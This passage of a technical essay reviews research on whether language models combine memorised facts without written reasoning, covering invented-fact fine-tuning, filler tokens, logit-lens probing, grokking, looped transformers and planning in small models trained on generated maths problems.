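Testing a model on invented facts removes the need to search its training corpus for memorised associations. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birthplace. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts, which means they continued the models' training on a small new set of texts.

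For 450 of the chains, the training texts also included the two-hop question, with both an immediate answer and a written-out one, to teach the models the task. For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts, each in its own document and in 30 wordings. The researchers then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Accuracy alone could have missed slight progress, so the researchers also measured the probability that the two open models assigned to the right city. Each model assigned it about the same probability as a city picked at random from the other answers.

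Balesni and colleagues tried two remedies. A model can only look up Hay's birthplace after it has found Hay, so the first fact has to sit in an earlier layer than the second. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, they would be in this order about half the time, and two-hop accuracy should be around 50%. It was near zero, so the wrong order could not be the whole explanation. The researchers still tried forcing the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into the early layers and the second facts into later ones. Accuracy stayed at chance. They then rewarded the model during training for representing the spouse at the end of the phrase describing them. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

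Llama 3 8B did answer some of the new two-hop questions correctly when both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document. This is not clear evidence of composition, because Russ and Showing now occur in one text and the model can link them directly. The model also succeeded when the prompt contained both facts along with the facts of ten other chains. It had to pick out and combine the right two, but it did not have to retrieve either from memory.

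The last experiment combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model could already recall that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts and 63 kinds of question, it recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions immediately. Since it can't compose with a fact it can't recall, the 20% is better measured against the 65%, which gives a success rate of something like three in ten.

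No training text could have linked this invented person to Odersky. The researchers call the result definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning, and for most of their question types that seems right. However, the names may hint at some answers. Virtanen is a Finnish surname, and one set of facts has her born in Finland, so a question about her country of birth may contain a hint, unlike a question about her favourite programming language.

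Balesni and colleagues don't know why one real fact makes such a difference. But the contrast means that a model that can't chain two facts from fine-tuning may still be able to chain facts it learned in ordinary training.

### Facts in the prompt and facts from memory

Newer models are still better at combining facts given in a prompt than facts they have to recall. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tests whether models, including some from the Kimi, DeepSeek and Nemotron families, can combine chains of Wikidata facts. On two-hop chains, every model succeeded 100% of the time when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37% to 64% of the time when it had to recall them. With four or more hops, no model succeeded more than 12% of the time from memory. Longer chains were hard even when the prompt supplied the facts. Kimi's accuracy fell from 99% at three hops to 58% at five and 29% at six.

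The models did best when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, so they could also use memory. At six hops, they scored 36% to 71% this way, compared with 4% to 29% from the prompt alone and 2% to 6% from memory alone. Even the lowest combined score is higher than the sum of the best prompt-only and best memory-only scores. The models may be using memory to confirm the individual links, or familiar names may be bringing the shortcuts back. Either explanation would fit the mixed view, in which several sources support one answer.

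Models can fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains all of them. In *Composition Collapse*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given every fact it needed and answered the separate questions correctly, but still failed 88.9% of the combined ones. The questions used artificial facts, and the model answered the separate questions correctly in fewer than a quarter of cases, so the figure describes a small and possibly unusual subset.

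### Counting to 300 before answering

Some newer models answer more multi-hop questions correctly when they have extra tokens to process, even if those tokens are unrelated to the question. This filler, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 upwards, goes between the question and the answer. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that replacing a chain of thought with dots did not help the commercial models of the time, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, later found that recent models do benefit, without any special training. With 300 counting tokens, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on three-hop questions about real facts rose from 18% to 34%. Greenblatt also found that repeating the question can help.

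Each filler token passes through all the layers and can attend to the question, so the model does more computation before it has to answer. A second copy of the question has the further advantage that every word in it can draw on the whole question. In the first copy, the model processes "the capital of the state containing" without access to "Dallas", because attention only covers the current and earlier tokens.

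Filler can give a model more attempts at a lookup, or room to do several things in parallel, but it does not let the model take a longer sequence of dependent steps. Unlike a written reasoning step, a fixed filler token is the same whatever the model has computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer, and the dependent steps still have to fit within the layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps, and calculates upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models.

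The improvement on three-hop questions is some evidence against plain memorisation. If Gemini 3 Pro had stored the link from subject to answer, it should need little extra computation to use that link. Stored links are also less likely for longer chains, since the number of possible questions multiplies with each hop. But extra tokens might strengthen a weak association, and the 34% could include some questions with guessable answers.

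Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, give another reason for caution. They tested 13 models on four-digit multiplication and on problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations, using the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. The effects differed widely:

| Model | Nested arithmetic, without and with filler | Multiplication, without and with filler |
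|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100.0% |

GPT-5.5 solved nearly everything without filler, so language models no longer all struggle with long calculations when they answer immediately. Filler helped the other models, but extra computation on the question is only part of the reason. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, and in one multiplication test the improvement remained. Because those tokens had no access to the problem, the model couldn't have used them to work on it. They may instead have changed how the model distributed its attention when it answered.

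### What filler positions contain

Brauer and colleagues studied what two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute while processing filler. Some of their questions combine real facts in ways that hardly any text does, such as "the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon" (74 + 6 = 80), or the age at which Mozart died plus 93. Others ask for the last letter of an Indian state capital's name, or give a small system of equations with random numbers.

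Even without filler, DeepSeek V3 correctly answered 54% of the questions that add a number to one fact. Filler raised this to about 72%. It also raised accuracy from 61% to 70% on the questions about letters and from 31% to 61% on the equations, but only from 21% to 24% on the sums of two facts. Filler placed before the question made no difference, which suggests that in these tasks the model needs to read the question before filler can help.

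When the model had to add two atomic numbers, the logit lens often showed the first number at the early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the total in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers usually still appeared but the total did not. The model had retrieved the facts but failed to combine them, which is a compositionality gap visible in its internal activations.

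To check whether the model uses this content, the researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They ran the model on one question but replaced the keys and values that attention reads at the filler positions with those from the other question. The other question's answer rose from about 96th place in the vocabulary to 11th, and it became the model's answer in 13% of pairs. For sums of two facts, replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of replacing all the filler, while replacing the other 41 had little effect. The intermediate results at those 12 positions therefore influence the answer, but since the model rarely switched to the other question's answer, it must also use information held elsewhere.

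Brauer and colleagues then tried to recover the intermediate results without knowing what to look for. They applied the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers and subtracted each token's average over all questions, which removes tokens that are always prominent. They added up what was left and kept the 50 highest-scoring tokens. On questions the models answered correctly, the true intermediate results were among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of cases, depending on the task and model. Another language model, shown the 50 tokens but not the question, named the intermediate results in 82% to 94% of cases.

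The second language model might have supplied some of those results from its own knowledge, so the researchers replaced the true numbers in the lists with random ones. For sums of two facts in Kimi K2, the second model's success rate fell from 90% to 28%. Most of the recovered numbers had therefore been in the list, though the names of chemical elements next to them helped the second model choose. The method only finds results that correspond to a word or number, so it could miss a computation spread over many weak contributions, as in a bag of heuristics.

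These sums avoid the main weakness of natural two-hop questions. Mozart's age at death is a memorised fact, but there is no reason for a model to have memorised 128 as that age plus 93. A model that gives the right total has most likely retrieved 35 and used it. This is composition in the sense that a later step works on an earlier result, but here the later step is an addition. The two-hop questions about birth years go wrong at a different kind of step, where the model has to look up a second fact under the name it has just found.

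### Tasks of about three minutes

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors measured how much models can do on a much broader range of tasks when prevented from reasoning in text before they answer. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success on a question to the logarithm of the time people need to answer it. The model's time horizon is the time at which this curve crosses 50%.

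Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes. This horizon has doubled roughly every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. When models can write out their reasoning, their horizons on software tasks have doubled about every 182 days, roughly twice as fast. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning. They also measured a question's difficulty by the fewest tokens of written reasoning that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve it. GPT-5.5 could answer half of the questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens.

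A question that takes a person three minutes may not have many steps, since the person might spend that time on one long multiplication or on trying to remember a name. The researchers acknowledge that the measure partly reflects memory, because some of the benchmarks test factual recall. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the human times for many questions, but the trend remained when the researchers used only questions with measured times. The trend is good evidence that models can do more in an immediate answer than they could a few years ago, but weak evidence about whether they do it in steps.

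### Can natural facts ever be free of shortcuts?

A defender of the shortcut view can reply that no filter guarantees a natural question is free of shortcuts. The developers of most large models keep their training data private, so Yang and colleagues had to search a substitute collection. They also searched Google for texts linking subject and answer, and the high scores on certain types of question remained. But a model can associate two names without having seen them together. A university's Norwegian-sounding name could lead a model to favour the title of the Norwegian anthem simply because both are Norwegian words, without the model identifying Norway as the university's location. Balesni and colleagues agree that filtering at this scale is too unreliable to support strong conclusions about memorisation.

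Shortcuts can explain some right answers to two-hop questions, but they can't explain why GPT-4o failed nearly 95% of the birth-year questions when it knew both facts. Those failures could have other causes, such as the unfamiliar task of filling in a blank without any reasoning, and the models tested date from 2024. With those reservations, the low score for years is more reliable than the high score for countries.

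Filters can also exclude questions that a model answers without a shortcut. When two names appear in the same document, a shortcut is available, but the model may not use it. SOCRATES would exclude the Dallas question because many texts mention both Dallas and Austin, yet replacing Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of Texas with that of another state changed its answer to match. A benchmark that discards such questions may leave out the facts that models combine best.

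The objection is much weaker where researchers control one of the two facts. In the programming-language questions, Llama 3 8B could not have memorised the link from an invented person to a real inventor, and it still answered some of them. This is enough to reject the claim that models never compose facts without writing out the steps. It doesn't show how often they do so with ordinary facts, or whether larger models are better at it, because Balesni and colleagues ran this experiment on only one small model. The improvement in Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop answers suggests that newer models are better, but those questions used only natural facts. Running the same test with invented people on models of that size would show whether the improvement comes from better composition or from more memorised associations.

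## Why separately learned facts often fail to combine

Llama 3 8B recalled two invented facts almost perfectly but could not combine them when it had learned them from separate documents. Training may teach a model to combine only the facts it has already had to combine, rather than a general operation for combining facts. This is hard to test in large models because nobody can list every combination in their training text. Researchers therefore train small models from scratch on invented worlds, where they choose every fact and combination. The models below answer immediately unless noted otherwise.

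### Training far past memorisation

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, generated 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. Each entity has 20 of 200 possible relations, and each of these points to an entity chosen at random. They trained an eight-layer network of the same type as OpenAI's GPT-2 on each of these facts individually. They also trained it on two-hop questions with their answers, about seven per fact, built from only 38,000 (95%) of the facts. The other 2,000 facts appeared in training only in isolation.

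After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned nearly all its training examples but correctly answered at most 9.2% of new questions that combined practised facts. After about 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on these questions approached 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. On questions that combined two isolated facts, its accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

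Neither a bigger world nor a larger model changed this pattern. More two-hop questions per fact did speed up learning. With 18 per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations of practised facts before it had finished learning the training examples, but it still failed on the isolated facts.

### Two lookups in two places

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and patching to find out how the trained model answers. Each question has three tokens: an entity and two relations. By layer 5, the model has looked up the first fact and holds the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. The layers above combine the bridge entity with the second relation to look up the second fact. A fact that can serve as either hop must therefore be stored twice, once in the lower layers and once in the upper layers.

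Storing two copies of each single fact still takes less space than memorising every answer. The training set has 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, so the model would store 80,000 items instead of 313,600. Wang and colleagues think this saving drives grokking, because their training includes weight decay, which constantly pushes parameters towards smaller values and so favours the solution that stores less. Stronger weight decay did make grokking faster. But training doesn't push the model to copy a fact into the upper layers if no question requires it there.

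Suppose a model has separately learned that Mira's teacher is Tobin and that Tobin's home town is Arvel. If someone asks for Tobin's home town, the lower layers retrieve "Arvel" and the upper layers pass it on. If someone asks for the home town of Mira's teacher, the lower layers retrieve "Tobin", and the upper layers then have to look up his home town. But training never required the upper layers to store that fact, so it exists only in the lower layers, which the computation has already passed. The model therefore can't answer, even though it has learned both facts. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the model finds the right bridge entity (here, Tobin) even when it fails such questions.

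A second task supports this explanation. The researchers trained a model to compare two entities, for example by age, and it succeeded even with isolated facts. A comparison also uses two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other's result, so the model can do both in its lower layers.

### Only the second fact needs practice

If the upper layers are the problem, an isolated fact should cause failures only when it is the second hop. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested the two positions separately in a world of the same size. The model eventually answered more than 80% of questions correctly when an isolated fact came first and a practised one second, but accuracy stayed near zero when the second fact was isolated, regardless of which kind came first.

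In the example, training might also include a question about the home town of Lena's neighbour, who is also Tobin. The upper layers would then learn Tobin's home town, and the model could answer the question about Mira's teacher even though it had never before combined the fact about Mira with another fact.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, showed that the limit applies to each fact separately. They trained a model on certain facts alone and as first hops, but removed every training question that used those facts as second hops. The model then failed on new questions that used them as second hops, while its accuracy on other questions was unaffected. Partway through training, accuracy was also higher for facts that had appeared more often as second hops.

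The first hop needs less practice because a language model reads from left to right. When it reaches "teacher" after "Mira", its internal state is the same whether or not a second relation follows, so learning the single fact also prepares the model for the first hop. In a comparison of three mixtures, however, the model learned to use isolated facts as first hops only when 80% of the facts were practised, not when 50% or 30% were.

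Ye, Yao and colleagues call this success illusory because it depends on isolated facts producing internal states that resemble those of practised facts. But their patching experiment shows that the model uses the bridge entity. They took the internal state that encoded the bridge entity in one question and inserted it into another question. If the first question had led to Tobin and the second asked for someone's birthplace, the model tended to give Tobin's birthplace. The same happened when the bridge entity came from an isolated fact.

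*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also examined what the upper layers learn from single facts. Accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers stopped layers 6 to 8 from attending to the entity in a single-fact question, so the answer must already have been present before those layers. Accuracy fell to nearly zero when they stopped the same layers from attending to the bridge entity in a two-hop question. They then trained the upper layers further on isolated facts, presented as internal states instead of words. This training included no new two-hop questions, but it greatly improved accuracy on two-hop questions in which the second fact was an isolated one.

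The failure also occurs with ordinary sentences. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Marti and colleagues (2026) trained models on facts about 100,000 invented people and asked them two-hop questions, such as when X's friend was born. In most of the settings tested, the models almost always failed when the question was about a person left out of the two-hop training questions, even when the models could name the friend and give the friend's birthday.

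### Running the same layers twice

A model that used the same layers for both hops wouldn't need a second copy of each fact. A looped model does this by passing information through one stack of layers and then through the same stack again. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* built one by giving the top four layers of its model the same parameters as the bottom four. It tested looped models on the invented world and on real facts from Wikidata:

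| First fact | Second fact | Standard model, invented world | Looped model, invented world | Looped model, Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near 0% | 97% | 79% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near 0% | 84% | 66% |

The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. In an appendix to the same paper, the looped model scored 80% when only the first fact was isolated and 60% when both were, and a looped model with a more modern, Llama-style design scored 54% with two isolated facts. But the internal states changed as the explanation predicts. The researchers compared the model's state for a bridge entity it had inferred with its state for the same entity when it had just read the name. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same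 direction, was 0.81 in the looped model and about zero in the standard one. The looped model can therefore treat an inferred Tobin much like one it has read about.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) also found in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* that a looped four-layer model could combine isolated facts. An eight-layer model with separate layers and the same amount of computation failed, so the benefit came from sharing the layers.

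Plain looping fails when training contains few combinations. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) trained models on only two two-hop sentences per practised fact, then tested them on a separate group of entities that had never been bridges in training. A plain looped model never answered more than 1.2% of these questions. Zhang and Chen then designed three looped models that convert the bridge entity back into the vector for its name before the second pass. Two of them answered almost every question when training rewarded only the final answer. When the researchers skipped the conversion in one of these two, accuracy stayed at 3% or below, even though the model had found the right bridge entity in at least 99.9% of cases. The second lookup therefore depends on how the bridge entity is represented as well as on where the fact is stored.

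Even the successful design did worse under ordinary language-model training, which trains the model to predict every token. Accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49%. During the decline, the model still recalled all the single facts and usually found the bridge entity, but it lost the ability to complete the second hop, for reasons Zhang and Chen don't know.

Changing the training data can help even without a loop. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) repeated each single fact with a blank token in front, which put the entity and relation where the second hop of a question would be. An ordinary eight-layer model then learned to combine isolated facts perfectly with 200 entities. It failed when only the isolated facts appeared in the new format, and it failed on all new combinations when training included no two-hop questions. With 2,000 entities,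 accuracy was still below 100% when training ended. So an ordinary model can learn to reuse isolated facts, but the training data has to connect them to facts it has practised combining.

### Does long training create the path?

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) question whether grokking is the moment when a model learns to reason. They trained looped models and used the logit lens to check whether the bridge entity appeared in the middle layers. On combinations of isolated facts, one model learned its training examples within about 100,000 steps, began to find the bridge entity reliably over the next 200,000, and used it reliably to answer only after a million steps.

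The researchers then trained another model with extra questions that paired each isolated fact with a practised one, in both positions. The model succeeded within 300,000 training steps, and the bridge entity appeared in every correct answer. He and colleagues conclude that the path forms early for practised facts, and that long training gradually connects rarely combined facts to it. This is plausible, but the extra questions gave the isolated facts the practice they had lacked. The experiment therefore shows that long training is unnecessary when such practice is available, but gives less evidence about what long training achieves without it.

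When the extra questions used isolated facts only as second hops, accuracy again rose late, as in grokking, but the bridge entity didn't appear in the middle layers. He and colleagues call this fake grokking. But the logit lens is a poor guide to what a model uses, in both small and large models. In the memorisation stage of Ye, Yao and colleagues' model, the logit lens could read the bridge entity in 92% of cases that involved practised facts, although patching it into other questions had almost no effect. In another of their experiments, the model at first represented the bridge entity in a readable form, then stopped doing so while its two-hop accuracy kept rising.

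Better evidence comes from an experiment in which He et al. continued training the models on 2,000 new facts, along with some old facts and their combinations. A model that had formed the path could use a new fact as the first hop almost immediately. It couldn't use one as the second hop, even though it found the right bridge entity. The "fake" models learned the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones.

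The failure at the second hop is hard to explain only by where facts are stored, since a looped model uses the same layers for both hops. The form of the bridge entity may matter, as in Zhang and Chen's experiment. In either case, the path isn't a rule that the model can apply to every fact it learns.

Ye, Yao and colleagues describe a similar gradual development in standard models. The model first memorises its examples, then combines practised facts in new ways, and finally becomes able to use isolated facts as first hops. A model they trained only on two-hop questions, without any single facts, also learned to answer new combinations, though more slowly. Learning facts separately is therefore neither necessary for combining them nor enough to ensure it.

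### What written steps change

Writing out "Tobin" solves the storage problem, because the name becomes an ordinary input token and passes through the lower layers again. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) work out what this saves. They consider N entities with R relations each and questions of k hops. Without written steps, they give two designs that work:

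- The model has k layers, each with an MLP large enough to look up any of the N × R facts. The width of each MLP grows in proportion to N × R.
- The vector for each entity already contains the results of every possible chain of k relations. Its length grows as Rᵏ log N.

With 20 relations, the second design has to store 400 results per entity for two hops and 8,000 for three. With a chain of thought, one layer is enough for any number of hops, and the vector length only needs to grow as R log N + k. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that any design without a chain of thought needs large vectors, large layers, or both. These results concern what a network can represent, and training may not find the best design. Still, the first design contains the same duplication that Wang and colleagues found in a trained model.

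### From small models to large ones

The worlds in these experiments contain unusually many combinations of facts. Wang and colleagues' main experiment had about seven two-hop questions per practised fact, whereas *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites a ratio of about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a widely used multi-hop question set. For its own test on Wikidata, it selected facts around 100 especially well-connected people to reach a ratio of 7.2. If combinations are as scarce in ordinary text as in 2WikiMultiHopQA, combining facts should be even harder for large models.

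Ordinary text repeats well-known facts in many wordings and positions, which may have some of the same effect as Venuto and Venuto's blank token. Large models also have more layers where they can keep a second copy of a fact, which would fit the deeper alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found for most facts. Texts probably require a second lookup about an unnamed country much more often than about an unnamed year, which could explain why GPT-4o did well on questions with a country as the bridge and badly on those with a year.

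Some results from larger models fit the explanation. Balesni and colleagues' model had some success when the invented fact came first and the real one second, the order that also works in small models. Biran and colleagues' back-patching, which fed a late internal state into an earlier layer, resembles one pass through a loop. But forcing second facts into later layers didn't help Balesni and colleagues' model. Storing a fact in the right place is apparently not enough if the upper layers can't recognise the bridge entity in the form they receive.

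Size alone seems to change little. Ye, Yao and colleagues repeated their main experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B and saw the same three stages, though the last was unstable. They describe their findings as preliminary guidance for large models, whose knowledge is much richer. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2026) indirectly suggests how slowly the ability develops in ordinary training. It tested models of several designs, trained on a trillion tokens of text, on a very simple two-hop question about birth years, where guessing would score 33%. Only transformers, the usual design for language models, beat guessing, and only at the largest size, 8 billion parameters, where they scored about 50%. The prompt contained all the facts, so the models didn't need to recall anything. Stronger models now answer such questions reliably.

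The stepwise view is the best of the three at describing what the small models do once they have learned to combine facts. They find the bridge entity, and changing it changes the answer. But the view's argument from the number of possible questions rested on the assumption that a model could store each fact once and apply it to the result of any other. A standard model needs a usable copy of a fact for each later step, and training creates that copy only if the model has used the fact at that step.

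The shortcut view is right that the model memorises two-hop answers early in training, and it correctly predicts near-guessing accuracy on novel pairs when the second fact is isolated. The mixed view correctly predicts that models can combine some novel pairs and not others, but it explains this by competition between a direct and a stepwise route. Here the model takes the same stepwise route for both kinds of pair, and it fails when the second fact is missing at the point where that route uses it.

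## Do small models trained on school mathematics plan or take shortcuts?

Small models trained on invented facts learn to combine only the kinds of facts they have practised combining. School mathematics tests a different skill, because the problem states every fact and the model has to decide which ones to use and in what order. Two studies trained nearly identical 12-layer versions of GPT-2 from scratch on such problems. Ye and colleagues concluded that their model plans a solution before writing it, but Lin and colleagues concluded that theirs uses shortcuts to reach its answers.

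### Problems built from a graph

Ye and colleagues wrote a program, iGSM, that generates unlimited word problems. It starts from everyday categories arranged in layers, such as schools, classrooms, backpacks and stationery. For each problem, it picks a few items from each layer and links some of them. Each link is a quantity given in the problem, such as the number of film studios at Central High. The text never includes totals, such as the number of classrooms of all kinds at Central High, so the model has to learn from many problems that a film studio counts as a classroom.

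The program then draws a dependency graph, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the second depends on the first. Each stated quantity depends on up to four others, one of which can be a random number. The arrows never form a loop, so the quantities can always be calculated in some order. Finally, the program writes one sentence for each stated quantity, shuffles the sentences and adds a question. Usually, some sentences describe quantities that are not needed to answer the question.

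All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7. Every number therefore lies between 0 and 22, and the model rarely fails because of difficult arithmetic. The training solutions calculate only the quantities the question needs, in a valid order and one operation at a time. Problem length is measured in operations, with up to 15 per problem in an easier training set and up to 21 in a harder one.

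Ye and colleagues reduced each solution to a template without names or numbers and gave each template a code from 0 to 22. They trained on problems whose templates had codes below 17 and tested on the rest, so no test problem shares its solution template with a training problem.

### Longer problems and short solutions

A second program checked every written step, and a solution counted as correct only if all of them were right. The model trained on up to 15 operations solved 99% of new problems of that length, 92% of those with 20 operations and 77% of those with 23. The best runs on the harder training set solved 96% of problems with 28 operations and 84% of those with 32.

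Having many layers helped more than having many parameters. On the problems with 32 operations, a 20-layer model solved 87%, while a 4-layer model with about twice as many parameters solved 27%. Since both models wrote out their steps, Ye and colleagues argue that the extra layers must help the model decide which steps to take, which the written solution leaves out.

In their small example, X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X, Y = X + 2, and the question asks for Y. A model that calculates whatever it can would write X = 5, E = 8 and Y = 7, whereas the shortest solution leaves out E. After writing X, the model can calculate either E or Y, so to skip E it has to take into account that Y does not depend on E. On the standard test problems, the model's correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary quantities, averaging 0.00 at every length when rounded to two decimal places.

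### What the probes read

Ye and colleagues trained probes for six properties to find out how the model chooses its steps. The last column of the table applies each property to the small example.

| Probe | What it reads | Correct reading once the model has written X = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| nece(A) | Whether the answer requires A | True for X and Y, false for E |
| dep(A, B) | Whether A depends on B, directly or through other quantities | True for Y on X and for E on X, false for Y on E |
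| known(A) | Whether the solution has already calculated A | True for X only |
| value(A) | The value of A, if the solution has calculated it | 5 for X, none for E or Y |
| can_next(A) | Whether the model could calculate A in the next step | True for E and Y |
| nece_next(A) | Whether A is both possible next and necessary | True for Y only |

An ordinary probe predicts one fixed property from an internal state, but here the property depends on which quantity the researchers choose. They therefore cut off the text at the point of interest, added the quantity's name between two markers, and trained a linear classifier on the last layer's state at the closing marker. They froze the model's parameters but added a small trainable change to its input vectors to help it process the unusual format.

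A probe of this kind might learn to solve the task itself. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure on a network with random parameters, and the probes did much worse. Most of the information must therefore have come from the trained model.

Before the first step of the solution, the nece probe was right for 99.8% of quantities in problems with 15 operations and 94.7% in those with 23. The can_next probe was right at least 99% of the time on the longer problems in the easier set. The dep probe found over 99% of the true dependencies, and the nece_next probe found 93% of the true cases even at 23 operations. Overall accuracy would be misleading for these last two probes, because always answering "false" would score 83% on dep and 92% on nece_next.

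When the question came after the problem, the researchers ran the dep probe before the model had seen the question. It was about 99% accurate, even for quantities that weren't needed to answer the question. Ye and colleagues point out that no training solution requires the model to work out these dependencies, and they suggest that this may be an early sign of more general intelligence. More simply, the model may benefit from preparing for a question it hasn't seen, but that can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was still about 98% or higher when the question came first.

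The probes also suggest that the extra layers help the model handle quantities further from the one in the question. In early layers, the nece probe worked best for quantities close to that one, and only deeper layers gave accurate readings for quantities many links away. Consistent with this, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) shows that when a network explores a graph in writing, one move at a time, each layer beyond the second can double how far ahead it searches before a move.

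The probing method leaves some doubt about when the model plans. It adds a quantity's name to the text, and the model processes that name through all its layers with access to the whole problem. The model may therefore not work out whether it needs the quantity until the name appears. High accuracy shows that the trained network can make this judgement, but not that it had identified the necessary quantities before it started to write.

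### Mistakes that the probes anticipate

Ye and colleagues also compared the probes with the model's mistakes. Because unnecessary steps were so rare on the standard problems, they kept each problem's text but asked about a different quantity. The model then wrote up to about 0.4 unnecessary quantities per solution in the harder set. Before the solution began, the nece probe had wrongly labelled 76% to 83% of those quantities as necessary, compared with an error rate of 8% to 10% over all quantities in these problems.

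In wrong solutions, the researchers looked at the first quantity the model should not have calculated at that point. In about half of these cases, the nece_next probe had labelled that quantity as necessary and ready, although the probe's overall error rate was below 2%. Many mistakes therefore seem to begin with a wrong judgement about what to calculate, before the model writes anything.

This link between probe readings and mistakes is better evidence for planning than the probes' accuracy alone, because it connects the readings to what the model does. It is still a correlation, since the researchers did not change the internal judgement to see whether the written solution changed with it.

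### Does a short solution require a plan?

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, repeated the experiment on the easier set with the same training recipe. Their model also solved problems longer than any it had trained on, but less reliably than the original model. It produced fully correct solutions to 77% of problems with 20 operations, compared with 92% for the original, and to 40% of problems with 23 operations, compared with 77%. Doubling the amount of training hardly helped. A second run with the same recipe gave the right final answer about ten percentage points less often at 23 operations.

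Correct final answers also became less reliable evidence of correct steps. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of correct answers followed an invalid solution. In about half of these, each line looked correct on its own, but a step used a quantity that the problem did not prescribe. Usually the wrong quantity happened to equal the right one, or a later step multiplied the result by zero. Ye and colleagues checked every step, so their reported accuracy does not include such lucky answers.

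Puduppully and colleagues questioned whether short solutions are evidence of planning, since the training solutions are all as short as possible. They trained another model on solutions that calculate every quantity in the problem. On problems with 15 operations, only 40% of its solutions contained no unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% for the standard model. Almost all of that 40% came from problems where every quantity was needed. So the standard model learned to write short solutions from its training examples, but it still has to work out the shortest solution to each new problem.

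Their other, more serious objection is that every training problem asks for the quantity at the end of the dependency graph, so a model could learn to work toward that quantity and ignore the question. The standard test can't detect this, because its questions also ask for the final quantity. It also contains few unnecessary quantities for the model to leave out, since half of its problems with 20 operations have none.

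The researchers separated the two possibilities with two tests:

- They added irrelevant sentences but left the question at the end point. At most 1.3% of the correct solutions contained an unnecessary quantity, so the model can ignore a good deal of irrelevant material.
- They asked about a quantity elsewhere in the graph. At 20 operations, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary quantities rose from 0.4% to 3.7% on ordinary problems, and from 1.3% to 9.6% on those with added sentences.

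Across these re-asked problems, 89% to 97% of the unnecessary quantities the model computed lay on the way to the old end point, although only 18% to 28% of the available ones did. In the small example, this would be like asking for X and seeing the model go on to compute Y, but hardly ever E. The model has evidently learned, to some extent, to work toward the end point.

Puduppully and colleagues conclude that short solutions alone do not establish planning, and they are right about the standard test. But when problems were re-asked with a new question, more than 90% of the correct solutions contained only the steps needed to answer the new question. A model that always continued to the old end point would have done much worse. The tested model may have avoided some unnecessary steps by stopping when it reached the quantity in the question, but that would not help it avoid side branches.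 The results fit a model that uses the question to choose its steps and is biased towards the kind of question it saw in training.

### The same kind of network without written steps

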